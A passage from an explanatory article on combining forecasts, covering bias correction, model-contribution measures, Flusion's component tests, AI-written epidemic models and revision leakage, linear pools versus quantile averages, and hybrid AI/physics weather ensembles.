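With the new model, the weights that cancel the bias do worse than equal weights because they rely so heavily on one model that its scatter no longer averages out. Grimbeck shows that, for any number of models with equal scatter and equal correlations, unequal weights can reduce the combination's bias only by increasing its variance. Subtracting each model's average past error avoids this trade-off. It also makes the replacement test easier to interpret, because a new component that differs from the old one only in its bias then leaves the combination unchanged.

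If the weights are fixed, correcting each component for bias before averaging gives the same result as correcting the combined forecast afterwards by the weighted average of the biases. The order matters for the median, because the corrections can change which forecast is in the middle. It also matters for trained weights, which should be based on the errors that remain after the correction.

Correcting a model for its estimated bias adds error because the estimate is uncertain. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 20 cases and the bias is estimated from four independent past forecasts, this uncertainty adds 20²/4 = 100 to the model's expected squared error. The correction therefore helps the model only if its true bias is larger than 10 cases.

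### Keeping a worse model for its bias

If the old machine-learning model gives a better mean, a forecaster could simply keep it. The objection is that this depends on two large biases continuing to offset each other, and biases can change sign when conditions change. In this invented example, the forecaster learns the biases in a calm period and then a new wave begins:

| Error | Calm period | New wave |
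|---|---|---|
| Growth curve | −20 | −40 |
| Old machine-learning model | +30 | −30 |
| New machine-learning model | +5 | −5 |
| Mean with the old model | +5 | −35 |
| Mean with the new model | −7.5 | −22.5 |
| Mean with the old model, corrected for calm-period bias | 0 | −40 |
| Mean with the new model, corrected for calm-period bias | 0 | −15 |

Keeping the old model reduces the error by 2.5 cases in the calm period but increases it by 12.5 in the wave. The old model would have looked better in a test that covered only the calm period.

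Simulated epidemics show that such reversals are realistic. In the Norwegian scenarios, Grimbeck's mean forecast was typically 23 to 26 hospitalisations too high when transmission was minimal, low or stable, but 46 too low when it was high. The overall bias was only +11, and subtracting 11 from every forecast would have increased the underestimate when transmission was high and hospitals were filling up.

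Bias correction is therefore fragile too, which helps to explain why Grimbeck's corrected forecasts usually did worse than the plain median. Fitting the correction to all the previous simulated epidemics, as if they were successive seasons, did not help. The method shifted and rescaled all the forecasts together, so it did not test correcting each model separately, but changing errors are a problem for both approaches.

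Correcting the bias separately for each phase of the epidemic would be safer in principle, but it requires data from several past waves. With less data, a forecaster can instead correct just part of the estimated bias and check how the combination would have performed if the bias had reversed. Low error correlation is a better reason than an offsetting bias to keep a weaker model, because it can reduce scatter whatever the direction of the biases. But correlations also change, as those between Grimbeck's models did with the level of transmission.

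### Measuring each model's contribution

The replacement test compares two versions of one component. In *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, Kim, Ray and Reich (2024) propose two measures of how much each existing component adds to the combination.

The simpler one leaves out one model at a time. A model's contribution is the error of the combination without it minus the error of the full combination, so a positive number means that the model helps. For the growth curve and the machine-learning model, using squared errors, this gives:

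| Machine-learning forecast | Squared error of the mean | Contribution of the machine-learning model | Contribution of the growth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 25 | 400 − 25 = +375 | 900 − 25 = +875 |
| 105 | 56.25 | 400 − 56.25 = +343.75 | 25 − 56.25 = −31.25 |

The machine-learning model contributes less after it improves. The growth curve's contribution turns negative, so the new model would do better alone than in an equal-weight mean with the growth curve.

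The other measure uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation among players. It calculates how much adding a model improves each possible combination of the other models. It averages these improvements over combinations of the same size, then averages the results across sizes. Kim and colleagues leave out the empty combination because it has no forecast and therefore no error to measure. Eight models require scoring 255 combinations, and each additional model roughly doubles that number.

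The leave-one-out and Shapley-based measures can disagree when models are nearly identical. Suppose 100 cases occur, the growth curve forecasts 80 and two machine-learning models both forecast 130. The squared error of the mean is 178. Without one of the machine-learning models it would be 25, so each has a leave-one-out contribution of −153. But without both it would be 400. The Shapley-based contribution of each is +17, because either model greatly improves a combination that lacks the other. A forecaster should therefore remove models one at a time and recalculate, instead of dropping every model with a negative contribution at once.

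### Accuracy and contribution in the US hub

Kim and colleagues first used a simulation with three models to test how bias affects a model's contribution. Two models had biases of −1 and −0.5, and the bias of the third varied. When all three forecast too low, the least biased contributed most. When the third forecast moderately too high, it contributed most because it was the only one that offset the others. At a bias of +1.5, it was the least accurate of the three, but the mean forecast had an average error of zero. Above +2, the third model overcorrected, and the model with a bias of −1 contributed most because it offset the third.

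A model with a poor forecast can still improve the mean, as happened with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts. For the week ending 25 December 2021, CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had by far the worst four-week-ahead forecast of nine models, with a weighted interval score (WIS) of 123, against 20 for one of its competitors. Yet it improved the mean forecast most, because it was the only model that forecast too high. Over the whole of 2021, however, more accurate models tended to improve the mean more.

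The larger test covered ten models' forecasts of deaths in the 50 states over 109 weeks, from November 2020 to November 2022. The combination was the equal-weight mean, and both contributions are reductions in WIS:

| Model | WIS | Shapley-based contribution | Leave-one-out contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 2.81 | 0.71 |
| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 42.8 | 1.87 | 0.17 |
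| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | 1.06 | −0.21 |
| CU-select | 47.3 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 49.8 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 52.1 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 52.6 | −0.13 | −0.70 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.94 | −1.00 |

A model's accuracy was a good but imperfect guide to how much it contributed to the combination. The rank correlation between accuracy and contribution was 0.93 for the Shapley-based measure and 0.83 for the leave-one-out measure. USC-SI_kJalpha was clearly less accurate than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID but contributed more on both measures. Leaving out any one of five models would have improved the mean, although three of those five had positive Shapley-based contributions.

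The table gives a model the worst score for any forecast it did not submit. Karlen-pypm ranked first on both contribution measures despite this penalty on the 6% of forecasts it missed. Other ways of handling missing forecasts produced similar patterns. The results apply only to the mean, because an outlying model has much less influence on the median.

### Removing models from Flusion

Flusion, the combination that won the 2023–24 US influenza challenge, included a failed attempt to add diversity. Its main component, GBQR, uses gradient boosting to forecast each quantile. The team worried that GBQR depended too much on the current level of influenza, so they added a second version without that input, GBQR-no-level, hoping it would make different errors. The third component, ARX, is an autoregressive model with an adjustment for the weeks around Christmas.

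After the season, Ray and colleagues scored every possible combination of the three, using only the data available on each forecast date:

| Components | WIS |
|---|---|
| GBQR and ARX | 29.9 |
| All three (Flusion) | 30.2 |
| GBQR | 30.3 |
| GBQR and GBQR-no-level | 30.4 |
| GBQR-no-level and ARX | 33.2 |
| GBQR-no-level | 33.9 |
| ARX | 39.5 |
| Baseline that repeats the latest count | 48.5 |

GBQR alone was almost as good as the full combination. ARX was the least accurate component by a wide margin, but adding it always helped slightly. GBQR-no-level was much more accurate than ARX, yet adding it slightly worsened a combination that already included GBQR. Hiding the level made the model less accurate without making its errors different enough from GBQR's to help.

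These scores also show that the appropriate measure of contribution depends on the decision. The leave-one-out contributions are 3.0 for GBQR, 0.2 for ARX and −0.3 for GBQR-no-level. The Shapley-based contributions are about 4.8, 0.4 and 1.4. GBQR-no-level does well on the Shapley-based measure because it would greatly improve a combination that had only ARX. But the leave-one-out result is more relevant to a team that intends to keep GBQR, because the team needs to know what GBQR-no-level adds to GBQR.

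Changes to the training data mattered far more than the choice of combination. When the team trained GBQR separately for each location, its WIS rose from 30.3 to 37.8. When they trained it on hospital admissions alone, without two older influenza data sources, it rose to 41.5. Leaving out the team's corrections for inconsistent reporting lowered it from 30.3 to 29.1, which was better than the full Flusion combination. The team did not report the replacement test that would show whether this version also improved the combination.

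GBQR would have won the challenge on its own. The official combined forecast had a WIS of 35.5, about 17% higher than GBQR's. But GBQR is itself a kind of combination, because each of its quantiles is the median of 100 fits, and each fit uses a random 70% of past seasons.

### AI-written models against the hub's forecast

AI systems can now write and test forecasting models much faster than people, so forecasters have many more candidate components to check. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, and a search algorithm decides which versions to develop further.

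For COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, the system searched for a new model for each forecasting period of the 2024–25 season. It chose each model by its WIS over the previous six weeks. The resulting forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's official combination.

Aygün and colleagues also asked the system to create hybrids of existing models. Of 26 hybrids, 11 beat both of the models they combined. Successful hybrids often joined different kinds of model, such as an epidemiological model with an autoregressive one, or gradient boosting with historical averages. Each hybrid is a single program that merges the ideas of two models, so these results are not evidence that averaging the two models' forecasts helps. In total, 14 AI-written models beat the hub's combination, but that test covered only three forecast dates in April 2025.

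The season-long comparison had a more serious flaw. Hospitals often report late, and the CDC revises its counts afterwards. Google's models used the counts as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the hub's teams had worked with the unrevised figures. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, reanalysed the results according to how much the latest count available to the hub's teams later changed:

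| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS relative to the hub's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Where the data barely changed, Google's models and the hub's combination were equally accurate. Nine of the 1,430 state-week pairs, those with the largest revisions, accounted for 20% of the overall difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that the revisions explain nearly all of the 11% advantage. The replacement test therefore has to use the data as they stood on each date. Otherwise, a new component scored on revised data could easily appear better than an old one whose forecasts were made at the time.

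Flusion's win doesn't have this problem, because its team submitted the forecasts in real time. Google's revised system also ran in real time, during the 2025–26 season, for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. It consistently matched or beat the official combinations, and Bracher and Funk report that it came first for all three diseases. But the revised system combined several AI-written models instead of selecting one. Its result therefore shows that one combination can beat another, while the evidence for a single AI-written model suggests something closer to a tie with the official combination.

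A single model's rank can also depend on the score. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that the Influpaint model ranked first of 36 on average WIS in the 2024–25 influenza challenge, but 11th on relative WIS. The relative score compares each pair of models only on the forecasts both submitted, which corrects for differences in difficulty.

The official combination has been hard to beat consistently. It came second in the 2021–22 influenza season and fifth of 17 in the next, and Flusion beat it in 2023–24. But *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that it was among the top forecasts in all ten seasons studied, while no type of model was consistently best. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to forecast more accurately, although the link was statistically significant in only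 four seasons.

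## Combining forecasts that state their uncertainty

When a forecasting hub takes the mean or the median of its models' forecasts, it usually does so one quantile at a time. It could instead average the probabilities that the models give to each number of cases. The two kinds of average have the same mean, but one can give intervals more than twice as wide as the other.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

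Let F(x) be the probability a model gives to x cases or fewer, and let Q(θ) be its quantile at probability θ. The **linear pool** averages the probabilities at each value of x:

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

The **quantile average** averages the values at each probability θ:

Q(θ) = w₁Q₁(θ) + w₂Q₂(θ) + … + wₙQₙ(θ)

Suppose a growth curve gives a normal distribution centred on 80 cases and a machine-learning model gives one centred on 120, both with a standard deviation of 10. The growth curve puts the probability of 90 cases or fewer at 84%, and the machine-learning model puts it at 0.1%, so an equal-weight pool gives 42%. For the quantile average, the two 25% quantiles are 73.3 and 113.3, which average to 93.3. Repeating these steps for every value and every quantile gives two very different forecasts:

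| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Two peaks, at 80 and 120 | One bell, centred on 100 |
| Mean | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 22.4 | 10 |
| 50% interval | 80 to 120 | 93 to 107 |
| 95% interval | 64 to 136 | 80 to 120 |
| Probability of 90 to 110 cases | 16% | 68% |

The pool's variance has two parts. With μᵢ and σᵢ for each model's mean and standard deviation, and μ for the combined mean, it is

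Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)² = 100 + 400 = 500

The second part is the disagreement between the models, which the pool includes in its uncertainty. Averaging the quantiles of normal forecasts instead gives a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the average of theirs, so the disagreement doesn't add to the uncertainty.

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, explain that the quantile average treats the forecasts as imprecise estimates of one true distribution, so their differences are noise. The pool treats them as alternative predictions, each with a probability of being right equal to its weight. The pool's assumption is more natural when a growth curve shows a wave that has peaked and a machine-learning model shows one that is still rising, because an outcome halfway between the two may be unlikely. If one model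 usually forecasts too low and the other too high, as in the calm month in Spain, the truth tends to lie between them and the quantile average is more suitable.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) shows what is at stake. It is the area under the squared gap between F(x) and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. WIS, the score the hubs use, approximates it with a limited number of quantiles. In the example, the scores are:

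| Cases that occur | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 90 or 110 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 80 or 120 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| 60 or 140 | 27.3 | 34.4 |

The quantile average has the better score if the outcome is between about 86 and 114, and the pool has the better score otherwise.

Krogh and Vedelsby's identity for the squared error of a mean also has a version for the pool. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, derive it by expanding the squared gap at each value of x and adding up the results:

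CRPS of the pool = Σ wᵢ·CRPSᵢ − Σ wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ

The second sum runs over all pairs of models, and Cᵢⱼ is the area under the squared gap between their two distributions. If 100 cases occur in the example, both models score 14.5 and C is 28.7, so the pool scores 14.5 − ¼ × 28.7 = 7.3. As with the mean, this guarantees only that the pool's score is no worse than the average score of its models.

### When the intervals are too wide or too narrow

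Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that the quantile average always has a lower variance than the pool. The quantile average also did better on economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation. But a narrower forecast is better only if the extra confidence is justified.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that if different probability forecasts are each calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, no weighted average of them is calibrated. For example, two calibrated models might each give an 80% probability that cases will rise. If rises and falls are equally common and the models make independent mistakes, cases will rise 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94% of the time when both give 80%. Their weighted average is still 80%, because averaging doesn't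 account for two separate pieces of evidence being stronger than one.

In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan extended the result to forecasts of quantities such as case counts. They found that pooling tends to increase the stated spread. The combined forecast is therefore too wide when the individual forecasts are calibrated, but the added spread helps when they are too narrow, which may explain why the pool has done well in so many applications.

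Error correlation matters too. Take two unbiased models whose errors each have a standard deviation of 20 cases and a correlation of r. The variance of their mean's error is 200(1 + r). The disagreement adds an average of 200(1 − r) to the pool's variance and nothing to the quantile average's. The table compares honest models, which state a standard deviation of 20, with overconfident ones, which state 10:

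| Error correlation | Actual typical error | Quantile average, honest | Pool, honest | Quantile average, overconfident | Pool, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 20 | 24.5 | 10 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 20 | 22.4 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 0.9 | 19.5 | 20 | 20.5 | 10 | 11.0 |

When the individual models are well calibrated, the quantile average and the pool are both too wide, and the pool is the wider of the two. When the models are overconfident, the quantile average is always too narrow, while the pool is too wide if the correlation between the models' errors is below 0.25 and too narrow if it is above. The pool also widens as the errors become less correlated, because the models disagree more, when it should narrow because their average is more accurate.

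In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) tested the quantile average on 49 studies of expert judgement. The quantile average gave the most informative forecasts, but a statistical test rejected its stated probabilities at the 5% level in 28 studies, compared with 3 for performance-based weights. This is consistent with the table for overconfident experts. The economists' forecasts support the opposite conclusion, so a forecaster should check the components' calibration before choosing a method.

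A forecaster with a long enough record can also correct the pool in two ways described by Wang and colleagues. The spread-adjusted pool multiplies the spread of each component by a constant c before pooling. In the first example, c = 0.5 reduces the pool's standard deviation only from 22.4 to 20.6, because the distance between the two centres stays the same. The beta-transformed pool instead passes the pooled probability through a curve with two parameters, α and β, which the forecaster estimates from past forecasts. If both are 1, nothing changes. If both are 2, a pooled probability u becomes 3u² − 2u³, so 25% becomes 16% and 75% becomes 84%. The pool's 50% interval, from 80 to 120, then becomes a 69% interval.

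### Medians and weights

With two equally weighted models, the quantile-wise median equals the quantile average. Suppose a third model forecasts 85 cases, also with a standard deviation of 10. The median is then identical to that model's forecast, while the quantile average has a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 10. The pool also has a mean of 95, but its standard deviation is 20 because it includes the disagreement between the models, which the median and the quantile average leave out in this example.

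With an odd number of models, taking the median of their cumulative probabilities gives the same forecast as taking the median of their quantiles. This is because the median probability at x is at least θ exactly when most of the models have their θ quantile at or below x. The irregular shapes that medians of a few models can take therefore appear with either method.

Weights affect the pool's width as well as its centre. If the growth curve in the two-model example gets a weight of 0.75, both averages are centred on 90 cases. The pool's standard deviation falls from 22.4 to 20, while the quantile average's stays at 10. Weights that give the most accurate centre may therefore give the pool the wrong width.

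The hubs prefer quantile methods partly for practical reasons. In *Learning to forecast*, Bracher, Koster and colleagues (2023) used the quantile-wise mean and median for a forecasting course because the students submitted only five quantiles each, not full distributions. To pool such forecasts, the software of Shandross and colleagues draws a smooth curve through each model's quantiles and assumes a shape for the tails. It then takes samples from each model, 10,000 by default, and calculates the combined quantiles from all the samples together.

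### Giving a growth curve an interval

A least-squares growth curve gives a single number for each day, so it needs an interval before either method can use it. One approach is to resample the residuals, the gaps between the fitted curve and the data. Daily counts are better for this than running totals, because an error in a running total carries over to the next day:

1. Fit the curve to the last 30 days and divide each day's actual cases by the number the curve implies.
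2. Multiply each fitted daily count by one of these 30 ratios, drawn at random, and add up the results to make an artificial running total.
3. Refit the curve to the artificial total, forecast the next 14 days and multiply each day's forecast by another random ratio.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the quantiles of the forecasts for each day.

The result reflects noise in the counts and uncertainty about the parameters, but it assumes that the curve has the right shape. In the earlier example of a logistic curve with an exact fit, every ratio is 1, so the interval for day 14 would have no width around its forecast of 372 cases. A Gompertz curve through the same three totals gives 1,184. Resampling residuals is therefore likely to give growth curves intervals that are too narrow, especially at long horizons.

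The alternative is to use past forecast errors at each horizon, which include the effect of a wrong shape. Bracher, Koster and colleagues built their benchmark for the German stock index in a similar way, from the changes over each horizon in the previous 1,000 days. For a growth curve, the forecaster can divide past outcomes by past forecasts and multiply the new forecast by the quantiles of these ratios. With invented ratios, the logistic forecasts become:

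| Days ahead | Forecast | 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of past ratios | Median and 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 608 | 0.8, 1.1 and 1.7 | 669 (486 to 1,034) |
| 14 | 372 | 0.6, 1.2 and 3.0 | 446 (223 to 1,116) |

The median ratio also corrects the curve's tendency to forecast too low. However, this method needs a lot of data. If past and future errors follow the same distribution, the next error falls between the smallest and largest of n independent past errors with a probability of (n − 1) / (n + 1). A 95% interval therefore needs at least 39 past forecasts. The Spanish validation month had 17 overlapping 14-day forecasts, which would support at most an 89% interval even if they were independent. Errors from that calm month would also have given intervals far too narrow for the Omicron wave.

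With a short record, a forecaster can fit a formula instead of reading off quantiles. Weather services use a method called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which gives a normal distribution with

mean = a₀ + a₁ × (average forecast)

variance = b₀ + b₁ × (variance of the forecasts)

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues use many runs of one weather model as their forecasts and fit the four constants to past data separately for each site and horizon. A forecaster could apply the same formula to a combination of growth curves and machine-learning models. Disagreement among the models would not widen the interval if b₁ were near zero, as in the quantile average, but would widen it if b₁ were large, as in the pool. Past errors would then determine how much disagreement widens the interval, which is useful because disagreement predicted the median's error moderately well in simulated outbreaks.

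### What one overconfident component does

Suppose the growth curve understates its uncertainty, forecasting 80 cases with a standard deviation of 2, and the machine-learning model forecasts 120 with a standard deviation of 20. The quantile average has a standard deviation of 11, little more than half the machine-learning model's, and a 95% interval from 78 to 122.

The pool's 95% interval runs from 76 to 153. It keeps the machine-learning model's upper tail, so it still covers an outcome of 130, which the quantile average misses. But its lower end is only about 4 cases below the growth curve's forecast, and neither interval covers an outcome of 70. Pooling protects against an overconfident model mainly on the side where another model has a wide tail.

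In a larger group, one narrow forecast has little effect on the quantile-wise median unless most of the others are narrow too. An extremely wide forecast is more of a problem for the quantile average, which, like any mean, is sensitive to extreme values. In a pool of eight equally weighted models, the same forecast contributes only one eighth of the probability, so it can greatly widen the 95% interval but hardly affects the 50% interval.

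### A comparison on US influenza forecasts

Shandross and colleagues tested the methods on two seasons of the CDC's FluSight project, 2021–22 and 2022–23. They combined 42 models from 25 teams, with equal weights, to forecast weekly hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead on 53 dates. The table shows averages over the states and territories, with the three best component models for comparison. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the interval:

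| | WIS | Average absolute error | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 31.9 | 47.3 | 40.3% | 85.0% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 33.4 | 45.3 | 33.2% | 69.9% |
| PSI-DICE | 34.3 | 46.2 | 39.0% | 78.1% |
| Linear pool | 34.4 | 52.4 | 57.4% | 96.0% |
| Quantile-wise median | 37.7 | 52.1 | 47.8% | 81.1% |
| Quantile average | 39.5 | 54.6 | 46.1% | 77.9% |
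| Baseline | 47.1 | 57.2 | 49.9% | 77.6% |

The pool had the best WIS of the combinations, 27% below the baseline's. The median's WIS was 20% below the baseline's and the quantile average's was 16% below. The pool's advantage over the median came from its intervals, since the median's central forecasts were slightly more accurate. Assuming lognormal instead of normal tails made almost no difference.

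Much of this is because the component models were overconfident. Ten of them forecast often enough to appear in the published comparison, and all ten had 95% intervals that contained too few outcomes, between 45% and 92%. Pooling widened the 95% intervals enough to make their coverage almost exactly right, but it made the 50% intervals too wide. Shandross and colleagues write that the quantile average did worst on every measure, but the quantile average's 50% coverage was closer to the target than the pool's.

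The pool's lead also depended on the season. It did especially well in 2022–23, when influenza came unusually early with a large peak and the median's intervals were too narrow. In calmer periods, the two quantile methods did better. Shandross and colleagues note that simple pools have tended to produce forecasts that are too wide in other short-term epidemic work, while a pool that left out extreme values did best for long-term COVID-19 projections, where the models were more overconfident. Two seasons are too few to show which pattern is typical. All three component models in the table beat every combination on WIS, although a forecaster would have had to pick them in advance.

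### Pooling AI and physics-based weather forecasts

Weather services run each model many times from slightly different starting conditions. They call each run a member and the whole set an ensemble. Putting the members of two models into one set produces a linear pool, in which each model's weight is proportional to its number of members.

The US weather agency NOAA put such a combination into operation in December 2025. Its hybrid ensemble, HGEFS, merges 31 members of the physics-based model GEFS with 31 members of AIGEFS, an AI model adapted from Google DeepMind's GraphCast. The AI members start from the same varied conditions as the physics-based ones and need about 9% of the computing resources. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hybrid outperforms both component ensembles on all major atmospheric fields, with better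 scores on CRPS, RMSE and the match between spread and error. It also improves forecasts of hurricane paths, but its forecasts of hurricane strength are worse than the physics-based ensemble's.

NOAA's summary gives no figure for the hybrid's gain. *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (insideHPC, 2025) reports that the AI ensemble extends forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours over the physics-based one, but this does not measure what pooling the two adds. At the launch, CBS News reported that NOAA was still working on the diversity of the AI models' outcomes. If the AI members are too alike, adding physics-based members should help most with the stated uncertainty.

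In a similar test in the United Kingdom, Sop Nkuiate and colleagues pooled the Met Office's high-resolution physics-based ensemble, MOGREPS-UK, with AIFS-CRPS, an AI ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The forecasts covered temperature at 130 sites, one to five days ahead, from November 2024 to January 2025. At each horizon, the researchers gave the more accurate model 80% of the weight and the other 20%. The pool beat both models at every horizon, even though the AI ensemble was less accurate on its own until day five. The researchers used the test period itself to decide which model got the larger weight, which slightly favours the pool.

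The CRPS identity shows how much came from the models' differences. At 48 hours, the disagreement term equalled about 12% of the pool's own CRPS, which puts the pool about 11% below the weighted average of its components. The test also included IFS, the European centre's physics-based model:

| Models in the pool | Disagreement term, as a share of the pool's CRPS |
|---|---|
| MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS (physics and AI) | 12% |
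| MOGREPS-UK and IFS (both physics) | 11% |
| IFS and AIFS-CRPS (physics and AI) | 9% |

Pooling two physics-based models worked almost as well as pooling a physics-based model with an AI model. The weakest of the three pools combined a physics-based model with an AI model trained on data produced with an earlier version of the same physics. When combining growth curves with machine-learning models, too, it may matter less whether the methods differ than whether the models share data and assumptions.

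A separate test used equal weights and the Met Office's global model. Correcting each model with ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) before pooling improved the pooled forecast, and correcting the pooled forecast again improved it further, especially at short horizons. This fits the result that a pool is uncalibrated even when its component forecasts are calibrated.

Services can also couple the two kinds of model. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) steers the large-scale weather patterns in a physics-based ensemble towards AI forecasts. In 207 forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026, this reduced both the error and the spread of wind forecasts, while the ratio between them stayed mostly the same. The probability forecasts therefore improved mainly because the errors were smaller, whereas pooling can also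 improve forecasts by widening intervals that were too narrow.
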